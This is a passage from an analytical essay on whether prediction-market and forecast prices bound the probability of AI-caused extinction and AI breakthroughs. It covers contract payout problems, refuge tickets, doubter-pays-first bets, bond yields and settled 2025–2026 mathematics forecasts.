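| 0.5 | 5.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 23.6% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | 75.6% | 93.7% |

The price is an upper bound on the probability only if m is at least 1. Someone who puts the danger at 10% would consider a 3-cent price fair if she thinks a dollar after the catastrophe would be worth 28% of a dollar now (m = 0.28). By comparison, the best-supported correction for longshot bias changes a 5-cent price by less than a cent.

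The exchange may also fail to pay. A commenter on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, points out that a market can't price an attack on its own servers, a hostile law or its own bankruptcy. If s is the chance that the exchange pays its winners after the event, the formula becomes q = p/(p + m(s − p)). With m at 1 and s at 0.5, a 3-cent price corresponds to a 6% probability.

The value ratio also differs between people. An Australian who expects her country to keep functioning after a nuclear war might value a payout more than an American would, but the contract pays in US dollars, which might buy very little by then.

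### When nobody is left to collect

If the event is human extinction, m is zero, and the fair price of a YES contract is zero whatever the probability, because the contract never pays anyone. A NO contract pays in every world that still contains people, so for its holder it is as safe as a government bond. A trader buys NO if it offers a higher return than the bond.

A trader who can't collect after extinction makes the same choice however likely extinction is. With five years until the contract resolves and a 4% annual return available elsewhere, buying NO isn't worthwhile once YES costs less than 17.8 cents, the same threshold as for an event known to be impossible. Below that level, the price doesn't have to reflect the risk, so a price of 3 cents is equally compatible with an extinction risk of 1% or 60%.

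Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of this. If two assets pay out on the same date, and money might be worthless by then because everyone is dead or nobody lacks anything, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about the worlds where money still has value. A YES contract and a bond maturing on the same day are two such assets, so comparing their prices can't reveal the chance of extinction, however many people trade and however well informed they are.

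Forum writers have reached the same result with a die. A contract pays a dollar if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, and refunds the buyer if it shows 1. The chance of winning is 50%, but the fair price is 60 cents, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. The writers call this gap an anthropic bias. If extinction cancels all bets, a contract's fair price is the probability of its event given that people survive.

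Extinction risk affects the fair price even of contracts that don't mention extinction. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a company builds AGI this year, a 20% chance that such an AGI kills everyone before the contract pays, and no other risk of extinction. Out of 100 cases, people survive in 97, and AGI arrives in 12 of those, so the fair price of a $1 contract on AGI is 12.4 cents instead of 15. If an event makes extinction less likely, the fair price is higher than the event's probability. By one forum estimate, the fair price for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips, was about 9.3 cents instead of 9.

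Both effects are small, and they occur only if extinction comes before the payout. If AGI arrives in March, the contract pays in April and the AGI turns on people two years later, YES holders have plenty of time to spend their winnings. Players in the die game also get their stake back, while a real trader goes without the money from the day she bets. The result therefore holds only for money she would have saved anyway.

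In the essay *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong plays down the problem of collecting winnings. Many disasters would take time to kill everyone, so some survivors might be able to claim theirs. He worries more that people who underestimate the danger lose nothing until the disaster comes, while those who overestimate it lose money every year.

Suppose the true risk is 2% a year. A trader who thinks the risk is zero and sells YES contracts at 1 cent has a 67% chance of going twenty years without a loss, although 1 cent is half the fair price if m is 1. A trader who thinks the risk is 10% and keeps buying YES will probably lose every stake over the same period. Money gradually moves to traders who see no danger, and their beliefs push the price down even when m is not zero.

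### Extinction prices on Manifold

In 2025 neither Kalshi nor Polymarket offered a contract on human extinction, so the prices people quote come from Manifold, which uses play money called mana. A question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 4% in January 2025, according to a list on Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*. Two similar questions stood at 5% and 13% that year.

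The 13% question came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction very likely. He set it to close without an answer in 2027, so that YES buyers could profit by selling if the price rose before then. *Bets on an Extreme Future* also recommends letting people bet on how others will bet later, when the event is closer and everyone knows more. This gives YES buyers a reason to trade, but they are predicting other traders' opinions. The higher price may also come from Yudkowsky's readers, who are more likely to find his question and to share his views.

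Questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced at 12% or 13%. Taken literally, these prices and Yudkowsky's 13% for 2030 imply no risk between 2030 and 2150. Forecasters on Metaculus, who do not place bets, were far less worried. In November 2025, they put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, on a question opened by the user jzima (2017).

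Many Manifold users conclude that these questions work as opinion polls. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists several of his own questions, including one on how AI would kill everyone. A commenter there calls them "mana-weighted polls" because traders can't gain from a YES resolution. A Manifold trader goes further about a question on extinction before 2030, arguing that when only one side can win, the rewards that normally make markets accurate work against accuracy. Under that question's rules, however, YES holders could collect if every human had been uploaded into a computer by 2030, leaving no biological humans, and Manifold still existed.

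Others reply that the bias can't be severe, because markets, forecasting sites and expert surveys all give figures of around 5% to 10%. A comment on Manifold cites the survey behind many such comparisons, in which 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. But the survey set no 2030 deadline, while the Manifold question at 4% did, so the similar figures are for different things. The figures could also agree because Manifold traders copy the survey results. One trader on the question about extinction before 2030 multiplied five Metaculus forecasts to get 3.6%, and thought the true figure was higher because the steps are linked.

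If the prices are polls, they are still evidence of what Manifold users believe, but they aren't upper bounds. The case for adjusting a low price downward rests on a record of people losing money on low-priced contracts, and no such record exists for questions that can't pay YES holders. The price of such a question may even be below its users' average opinion, since those who expect to survive can profit by buying NO.

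### Disasters that people survive

Most people who live through a disaster are poorer afterward, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. Economists often assume that the coefficient of risk aversion also sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. If the coefficient is 1, halving someone's spending doubles the value of her next dollar, so m is 2. If the coefficient is 2, as Andrews and Farboodi assume, m is 4.

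A YES contract on such a disaster works like insurance, and people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If m is 2, a price of 3 cents implies a probability of 1.5%. Premise 3 holds here, and the price is an upper bound, at twice the probability.

The same reasoning applies to someone who fears losing her job to AI. A translator might pay 20 cents for a $1 contract on rapid AI progress that she thinks has a 10% chance of paying out, because she would need the money most if it did. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who bid up AI stocks because those stocks would pay well if AI took away their other income. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface, but the mechanism is standard in finance.

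All this assumes that dollars keep their value. A disaster that caused severe inflation or closed the banks would reduce m, possibly to well below 1, even if nearly everyone survived.

### A boom

If AI makes people much richer, they will need the payout less, so m, the value of a dollar if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't, is likely to be below 1. If spending triples and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, m is one third. A 3-cent price then corresponds to a probability of 8.5%, and a 13-cent price corresponds to 31%.

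However, money could also be worth more during a boom, because its owner could invest it at very high returns. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy where AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people badly want to have money at that moment. This pushes one-year interest rates up to between 10% and 16% beforehand. For these households, m is above 1. If m is 2, the 13-cent price corresponds to a probability of 7%.

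The same price therefore fits any probability from 7% to 31%, depending on which effect is stronger. This range matters only if the event in the contract changes what money is worth. Greg Brockman's remarks in September 2026 about OpenAI having reached AGI did not make people three times richer, so m is close to 1 for a contract on such an announcement. For a contract that requires AI to double economic output, m could be almost any value in the table.

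### Smaller disasters and near misses

One way to avoid the payout problem is to bet on disasters that would leave people able to collect. On Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, traders choose among periods. In February 2026, the probabilities were 3% for the period ending in 2030, 36% for all periods ending by 2050 combined, and 22% for never. Only eight people had traded on it.

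Turning such a price into a probability of extinction requires an assumption about how the probability of a disaster changes with its death toll. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, a 3% risk of a million deaths means about a 0.2% risk of eight billion. Plagues and wars roughly follow this kind of pattern, but many people who worry about AI expect something closer to all or nothing, with few deaths until AI kills everyone.

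If they are right, a contract on a million deaths has the same defect as one on extinction. Suppose half of the disasters that would trigger it kill everyone, and a dollar keeps its usual value in the other half. A dollar paid in a disaster is then worth half its usual value on average (m = 0.5), so a price of 3 cents implies a 5.8% chance of the disaster and a 2.9% chance of extinction. The defect is worse for contracts with a higher threshold, such as the Manifold question on AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030, which stood at 5% in March 2025.

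A series of contracts on increasingly large catastrophes would at least show whether their prices are consistent. In 2025, one such series on Manifold gave a 55% chance that AI would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that it would kill at least 10,000, although the larger death toll cannot be more likely than the smaller one. Each question had fewer than 15 traders.

Armstrong proposes betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or laboratory accidents. These happen repeatedly and people survive them, so traders who underestimate the danger also lose money.

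The objection in the exchange on Overcoming Bias is that AI doom may not have near misses, because an AI that improves itself and gets out of control would inevitably win, leaving no second chance. The reply is that every existential harm has many near misses to bet on, and that someone who can't find any has written too simple a scenario. This seems right about accidents involving less capable systems, which would show how often safeguards fail. But as the original commenter also noticed, someone still has to estimate how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Contracts on near misses can't settle that ratio, and the risk depends heavily on it. If near misses have a 30% chance in a given year, that year's risk of catastrophe is 1.5% if one in 20 becomes a catastrophe, but 0.15% if one in 200 does.

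### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson proposes selling something that becomes more valuable in a disaster. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* describes underground refuges, each paired with a nearby resort that is just as plain but offers little protection. For example, a $2 million shelter can hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. People would buy and sell tickets for stays on particular future dates, and the difference between the refuge and resort prices would reflect the chance of a disaster.

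Suppose a week costs $300 at the resort and $800 at the refuge. If buyers value being inside during a disaster at $1 million, the extra $500 implies a 0.05% chance of a disaster that week. If they value it at $100,000, the implied chance is 0.5%. An observer must still know what survival is worth to the buyers, just as the contract formula requires m. But fear of a disaster raises the price of a refuge ticket, whereas fear of extinction adds nothing to the price of a YES contract.

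Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* adds tickets that are valid only if some earlier event happens, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Under that condition, the price of a resort ticket would rise with the chance of the event, and the price of a refuge ticket would also rise with the chance that a disaster follows it.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias objects that most holders of refuge tickets would never reach the refuge in time, so the price would be a poor guide to the risk. AI poses a bigger problem, because the premium reflects only disasters in which a refuge helps. If people expect a hostile AI to kill those inside as easily as those outside, they will pay nothing extra for a ticket, however likely they think that disaster is. Refuge tickets would work better for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, including those that AI helped to cause.

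### Bets in which the doubter pays first

Two people who disagree about extinction can still bet if the one who doesn't expect it pays at the start. Caplan, an economist, describes such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Under the terms they agreed in 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can use the money before any catastrophe.

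The bet is a loan that the borrower repays only if people survive. If the pessimist receives X now and owes Y after T years, and could earn a return of r a year above inflation, he breaks even when the probability of extinction is

q = 1 − X(1+r)^T / Y

For a $100 loan and a $200 repayment after 13 years, q is 50% if r is zero, 35% if r is 2% and 17% if r is 4%. So Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't show that he put the chance above 50%. He was borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which could be a reasonable deal even for someone much less worried.

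The main weakness is that the pessimist may not repay, since a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030. The lender therefore has to trust him or ask for collateral. Collateral removes much of the benefit, because a pessimist who can set aside $200 could spend it now. When the AI-safety campaigner Greg Colbourn took a similar bet for 10,000 euros, a commenter told him he would do better to donate money to his cause immediately than to lock up twice the amount. Colbourn answered that his only other source of credit was crypto-backed loans at about 10% interest.

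The bets are also rare. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan complains that, despite Yudkowsky's large following, nobody else had offered him the same terms until Colbourn did. A few private bets between people with reputations to protect can show what those people think, but they don't produce a market price.

### Interest rates as a bet on survival

Buyers in the huge market for government bonds are on Caplan's side of the bet. Someone who buys a 30-year bond hands over money now and gets it back later if the world survives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond yields should therefore reveal what investors expect from AI. People have no reason to save if they expect to be dead, and little reason if they expect to be rich. If many investors believed either, they would lend less, and real interest rates (rates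 after inflation) would be high.

In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, their expected spending growth (multiplied by the risk coefficient), and the yearly chance of extinction. A 20% chance of extinction within five years, or over 4% a year, would add more than four percentage points to the five-year rate.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected the economy to grow by 30% a year. He added that rates would be a poor guide to smaller changes, such as growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues wrote that rates are low either because markets are right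 that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because they badly underestimate its likelihood.

Some critics doubt that people who fear extinction borrow and spend in response. Such people may prefer to act as though they will survive, since their choices won't matter if they don't. If so, interest rates would stay low even if investors were quite worried.

The 2.75% rate gives a very loose ceiling on the risk of extinction. If impatience accounts for 1 percentage point and growth for 1.5, the remaining 0.25 points imply an extinction risk of 0.25% a year, or about 7% over 30 years. If impatience and growth together account for only 0.75 points, the remaining 2 points imply 2% a year, or about 45% over 30 years. Investors also save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers rates, so the risk they perceive could be higher still.

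Changes in yields avoid some of this guesswork, because impatience is unlikely to shift in the week an AI company releases a model. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

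Yields should have risen if investors had become more worried about extinction or more hopeful about growth. In the paper's simple model, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 points. Thirty drops of 0.098 points add up to almost 3 points, so unless other news reversed some of them, investors must have put the chance of extinction or limitless wealth at about 3% a year before ChatGPT appeared. That is hard to believe, which suggests that something else moved the yields.

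Economists have proposed several other reasons interest rates could stay low even if AI speeds up growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt safer and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a newer model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate still falls almost to zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. Having more of the same goods makes another dollar less useful, but a new drug that adds ten years of life makes it more useful, so people who expect such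 a drug would save for it.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the test with 47 models, 23 of which anyone could download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two groups use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both. If bond investors were reacting to the danger of extinction, they would have become less worried when closed models came out and more worried when open ones did, which is hard to explain unless they think open models are the dangerous ones.

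## Low forecasts for AI breakthroughs that have since been settled

Contracts on mathematics or benchmark scores are a fairer test of whether a low price on AI is an upper bound than catastrophe contracts are, because they avoid the payout problem. A dollar is worth the same to its owner whether or not a computer has just proved a theorem. Many of these questions have now been settled. Forecasters and traders gave low chances to several advances that then happened in 2025 and 2026. They also gave low chances to an AGI announcement and to AI-driven unemployment in 2025, and neither happened.

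### Forecasts made in 2022

The best-documented low numbers are forecasts rather than market prices. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of various disasters and many smaller developments, without trading with one another. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

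| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
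| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One low figure of this kind means little. The first three rows show the probability each group gave to the scores models later reached, so nobody fixed those thresholds in advance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one result in ten land in the top tenth of her range.

Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't independent, because a better model tends to do better on every test at once. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. If the four always came together, that chance could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters probably underestimated AI progress, but the evidence for that is closer in strength to one bad miss than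 to four independent ones.

An earlier experiment had the same result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margin. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd did much better and, along with Steinhardt, was the best calibrated. So a low forecast of AI progress is more reliable from some groups than from others, and an observer usually can't tell which kind of forecaster is setting a contract's price.

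Lower forecasts of progress would have been more accurate in other parts of the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

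Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. Forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen are usually right, but AI benchmarks were an exception.

### The Riemann hypothesis at 3% and 8%

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In October 2025, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 3% for an AI model, 8% for a human and an AI working together, 3% for a human without significant AI help, and 86% for no proof.

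On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers.

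An event priced at 8% on Manifold came true, but only twenty people had traded in the market, for a total of 363 units of play money, about a third of what Manifold gives one new user. A copy of the page with a later date, February 2026, shows 20% for the winning answer, a human and an AI together. Its total volume is only 282 units, and volume can't fall, so that copy is probably older than its date. Whichever price came first, a few small bets moved the price between 8% and 20%.

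The market's rules also make its prices less reliable as forecasts. If nobody produces a verified proof by 2028, the market resolves as N/A, which on Manifold cancels the bets and returns the stakes. A trader who bought "no proof" at 86% could therefore never make a profit, and a trader who bought one of the other answers could lose only if a proof arrived by a different route. Traders who took these rules seriously would have pushed the three routes to a combined price near 100%, but the combined price was 14%. The 3% and 8% were opinions about the hypothesis expressed as prices, much like Manifold's prices on human extinction.

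The market has also not resolved yet, because the rules require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. The Clay institute takes a similar position on its own prize. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports its view that mathematicians must understand the proof as well as verify it. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him, so "human and AI together" looks like the winning answer. Holders of "AI model" could still argue that their answer is correct, because the rules require only that the AI work "mostly" independently.

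### What other forecasters expected that week

Forecasts from more people are better evidence. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that Metaculus's central estimate for a solution was 2035 only days before the announcement. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The Metaculus estimate had been December 2059 in November 2025, from 21 forecasters, and was still in the 2040s in July 2026. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

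A median forecast of 2035 still leaves some chance of a proof this year. If the chance is the same every year, a median in the middle of 2035 means roughly an 8% chance in the next twelve months, while a median of December 2059, seen from November 2025, means about 2%. So the Metaculus crowd gave a low probability to what happened, but its estimate for the coming year had roughly quadrupled within a year.

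Other forecasts were as low or lower. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, even though OpenAI had solved one in September. When someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a steady rate, the Metaculus date implies about 0.9% for 40 days. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

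By then a few people did know. Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from October 6 to November 16, four days before the announcement. Williams shows a chart of a Polymarket contract about which mathematical problems AI would solve, and says he doesn't need to label the day of the announcement. If the price jumped only on that day, nobody with inside knowledge had moved it much beforehand, and the low price in the days before was no evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed.

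Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on August 10, 2026, describes asking Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the function's zeros obey the hypothesis. A proof came three months later, though an outsider could reasonably have read the published results as a sign that one was years away.

### Prices on the other mathematical results of 2026

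The Riemann proof was the last in a series of AI results in mathematics. Fortune reported in July that an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and that AI had since settled the Jacobian conjecture. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) dates OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem to September 8. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 results.

The most useful market here is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* It uses the open problems in a Wikipedia article as it stood on August 1, 2025, so nobody could add easy problems later. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis. On October 29, 2025, traders put the chance of an AI proof before 2026 at 17% and before 2027 at 18%. These prices implied a 17% chance of a first proof in the last two months of 2025 but only a 1% chance in all of 2026, which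 is implausible. By December 14 the prices were a more sensible 3% and 13%. The price for a proof before 2027 reached 29% in April 2026, and an AI solved one of the conjectures before the end of that year.

Contracts with later deadlines never had low prices, so the surprise in them is the timing. In June 2026, Accrue, a site that lists Manifold markets, showed "Will the Navier-Stokes problem be solved by 2030?" at 27%, with 67 traders. At a steady rate, that price implies about a 2% chance in any three-month period, and OpenAI's solution arrived within three months. Coinrithm, another listing site, showed a question on an AI resolving the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 at 41.9% that same month, which implies about 6% a year.

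Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which covers any of the six problems, was at 31% in July 2025, with 173 traders and about 66,000 units of play money. Manifold's version with a 2035 deadline was at 50% in February 2026. The 2030 question requires the AI to produce the whole argument without any new mathematical insight from people. Alpöge's guidance might disqualify the Riemann proof. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result is a stronger candidate because the people who coordinated that work weren't acting as experts in the subject.

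Another Manifold market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, stood at 5% in December 2025 and 3% in April 2026. It resolves NO if anyone else publishes a valid proof first, and Anthropic's mathematician did. As with Kalshi's contract on a Clay award, the low price was not an upper bound on the chance of a proof by anyone.

The comments under the OpenAI question also show how its price stayed as high as 3%. One user put the chance for the year below 1 in 100,000, but wrote that it wasn't worth tying up play money for so long.

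### Cheap AI contracts, chosen by rule

People remember the markets that were embarrassingly wrong, so a list of famous misses can't show how often low prices are too low. The table below includes every AI market discussed so far whose event traders had priced at 20% or less and had either happened or become impossible by December 5, 2026. Where there is more than one price, the table gives the earliest.

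| Event and market | Price | Time left | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2026 (Manifold) | 17% | 9 weeks | No |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 (Manifold) | 18% | 14 months | Yes |
| AI, alone or with a human, proves Riemann by 2028 (Manifold) | 11% | Over 2 years | Yes, journal review pending |
| AI writes out a Riemann proof by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | 1% | 2 weeks | No |
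| OpenAI is first to prove Riemann before 2027 (Manifold) | 5% | 12 months | No, Anthropic was |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 (Polymarket) | 0.1% | Last trades | No |
| OpenAI claims AGI in 2025 (Manifold) | 15% | Unknown | No |
| AI directly tied to a rise in US unemployment by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | 2% | Last price | No |
| A language model listed as an author of a peer-reviewed paper by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | 5% | Last price | No |

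The fourth row comes from Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which had 178 traders. Its terms were looser than its title suggests, since an AI that reproduced a human's proof would have counted. The Clay institute had to accept the proof first, however. The last two rows come from a single Manifold user's markets, all of which Accrue lists regardless of result. The listing gives only final prices, which were 2% and 5% for these two and suggest that both resolved NO.

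The prices sum to 0.74, which is the expected number of events if every price was accurate. Two happened, but two or more would happen about one time in six if the prices were accurate and the events independent. The two events also overlap, because the Riemann proof is one of them and is enough to settle the other. These nine markets can't show whether low AI prices are too high or too low.

The sample is also far from complete. Only one of the nine markets used real money, and none is about a benchmark score or a model's release date, although exchanges list both kinds. The prices were taken at very different times, from the final trade to more than two years before the deadline. A proper study would record the price of every AI contract on an exchange at, say, 90 and 30 days before the deadline. Prices close to the deadline are of very little use, since most of the uncertainty has gone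 by then.

Adding markets on model release dates would probably add many NOs. An exchange can list the same model under several deadlines, such as the end of March, April and May. If the model comes out in June, all three contracts resolve NO, and a count of contracts includes three correct low prices for one late model. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa with a July 2025 deadline, is a similar case. Its median forecast was 1% from 73 forecasters in November 2024. No AI solved one in time, and the first solution came 14 months after the deadline.

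Six of the seven events in the table that didn't happen had a deadline at the end of 2025, and both events that did happen came in 2026.

### Why hits come in clusters

Contracts on AI breakthroughs all depend on the pace of AI progress, so many unlikely breakthroughs happen in the same year when progress is fast, and almost none happen when it is slow.

Suppose there are 20 contracts, each priced at 5 cents. There is a 90% chance of a slow year, in which each contract pays with probability 1%, and a 10% chance of a fast year, in which each pays with probability 41%. Each contract's overall chance of paying is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so every price is correct.

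The number of payouts still varies widely. A slow year averages 0.2 payouts, with an 82% chance that none of the 20 contracts pays, while a fast year averages 8.2. Eight or more contracts pay in about 6% of all years. If the contracts were independent, the chance of that would be around 1 in 350,000, and an observer who saw eight payouts would conclude that the prices had been far too low.

Contracts from the same year are correlated because they share a cause. The variance of the payout rate between the two kinds of year is 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.05)² + 0.1 × (0.41 − 0.05)² = 0.0144. Dividing this by 0.05 × 0.95 gives a correlation of 0.30 between any two contracts from the same year. By a formula from survey statistics, n such contracts carry about as much information about the average payout rate as n/(1 + 0.30(n − 1)) independent ones. That is 3 for 20 contracts and only 3.3 for 1,000, so observers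 soon learn more from additional years than from additional contracts in the same year.

OpenAI released about 700 results on October 6. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, and Williams counts 706 significant results. If an exchange had listed a 3-cent contract on each, hundreds of longshots would have paid out on the same day because of one company's systems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) likewise describes dozens of open problems being resolved within a few months. Results that cluster like this are not hundreds of separate tests of whether 3-cent contracts are underpriced.

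Clustering can also make low prices look too high. In nine years out of ten, the 5-cent contracts in the example pay 1% of the time, so buyers lose 80% of their money. A researcher who collected data only in those years would report a severe longshot bias and advise treating 5 cents as a generous upper bound. That advice would be wrong, because buyers recover their losses in the tenth year. A record of AI contracts that ends in 2025, such as the cheap contracts with 2025 deadlines in the table above, has the same weakness.

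A single fast year can't refute a defender of low prices, who can always say that the year turned out to be a fast one. If the defender put the chance of a fast year at 10% and a critic put it at 30%, a fast year favors the critic by 3 to 1, whether 8 contracts pay or all 20 do. Misses in separate periods are stronger evidence that the forecasts were too low. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in Steinhardt's experiment of 2021 to 2023, and then AI progress in mathematics in 2026. If those periods were independent and each had a 10% chance of being fast, the chance of both being fast would be 1 in 100. They weren't fully independent, because fast progress in one year makes it more likely in the next, but forecasters should have allowed for that by 2026.

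The hits before November deserve less weight for a second reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, concedes that until then one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Among hundreds of open problems, some will be easier than they look, and AI will solve those first. The Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign, so a critic of low forecasts should give it more weight than a result that became famous only after AI had solved it.

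Because related contracts share a cause, a payout on one should change the price of the others. In the example, the first payout raises the chance that the year is fast from 10% to 82%, which raises the fair price of each remaining contract from 5 cents to about 34 cents.

Real traders made a similar adjustment after the Riemann proof. According to Mowshowitz, the price of a real-money contract on someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. (P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) No new result on P versus NP had appeared. He calls the jump an overreaction, but he thinks 5% had been too low and that contracts with later deadlines were still underpriced after the jump.

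An observer can check whether a contract's price has adjusted in this way. If the price hasn't moved after related breakthroughs, its low level is weak evidence, since traders may not have taken in the news. After Navier-Stokes was solved, the superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be, and that forecast should have been revised much more than it was.

### Announcements, deployment and harm

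The forecasts that were clearly too low were all about what AI systems can do. Other AI questions also depend on what people and institutions decide, and there is less evidence that forecasts on those have been too low.

OpenAI didn't announce AGI in 2025, as the low market prices had implied. The 2026 market is still open and depends on how Greg Brockman's September remarks are interpreted, so it can't yet be counted as a correct or incorrect forecast. On a similar question in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The outcome will depend partly on how Bostrom uses the term "AGI", whose meaning is disputed.

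Official recognition can lag far behind capability. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* traded at 61 cents in May 2026. In July, several models reached gold-medal standard or better on that year's problems, as Polymarket's own commentary noted, but by August the price had fallen to 15 cents. The rules name the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize as sources for the result, and traders doubted that either would declare a winner by December. The price therefore reflected the chance of official recognition rather than AI capability, as did Kalshi's price for the next Clay award, which Octagon AI recorded at 40% in February and 15% in April.

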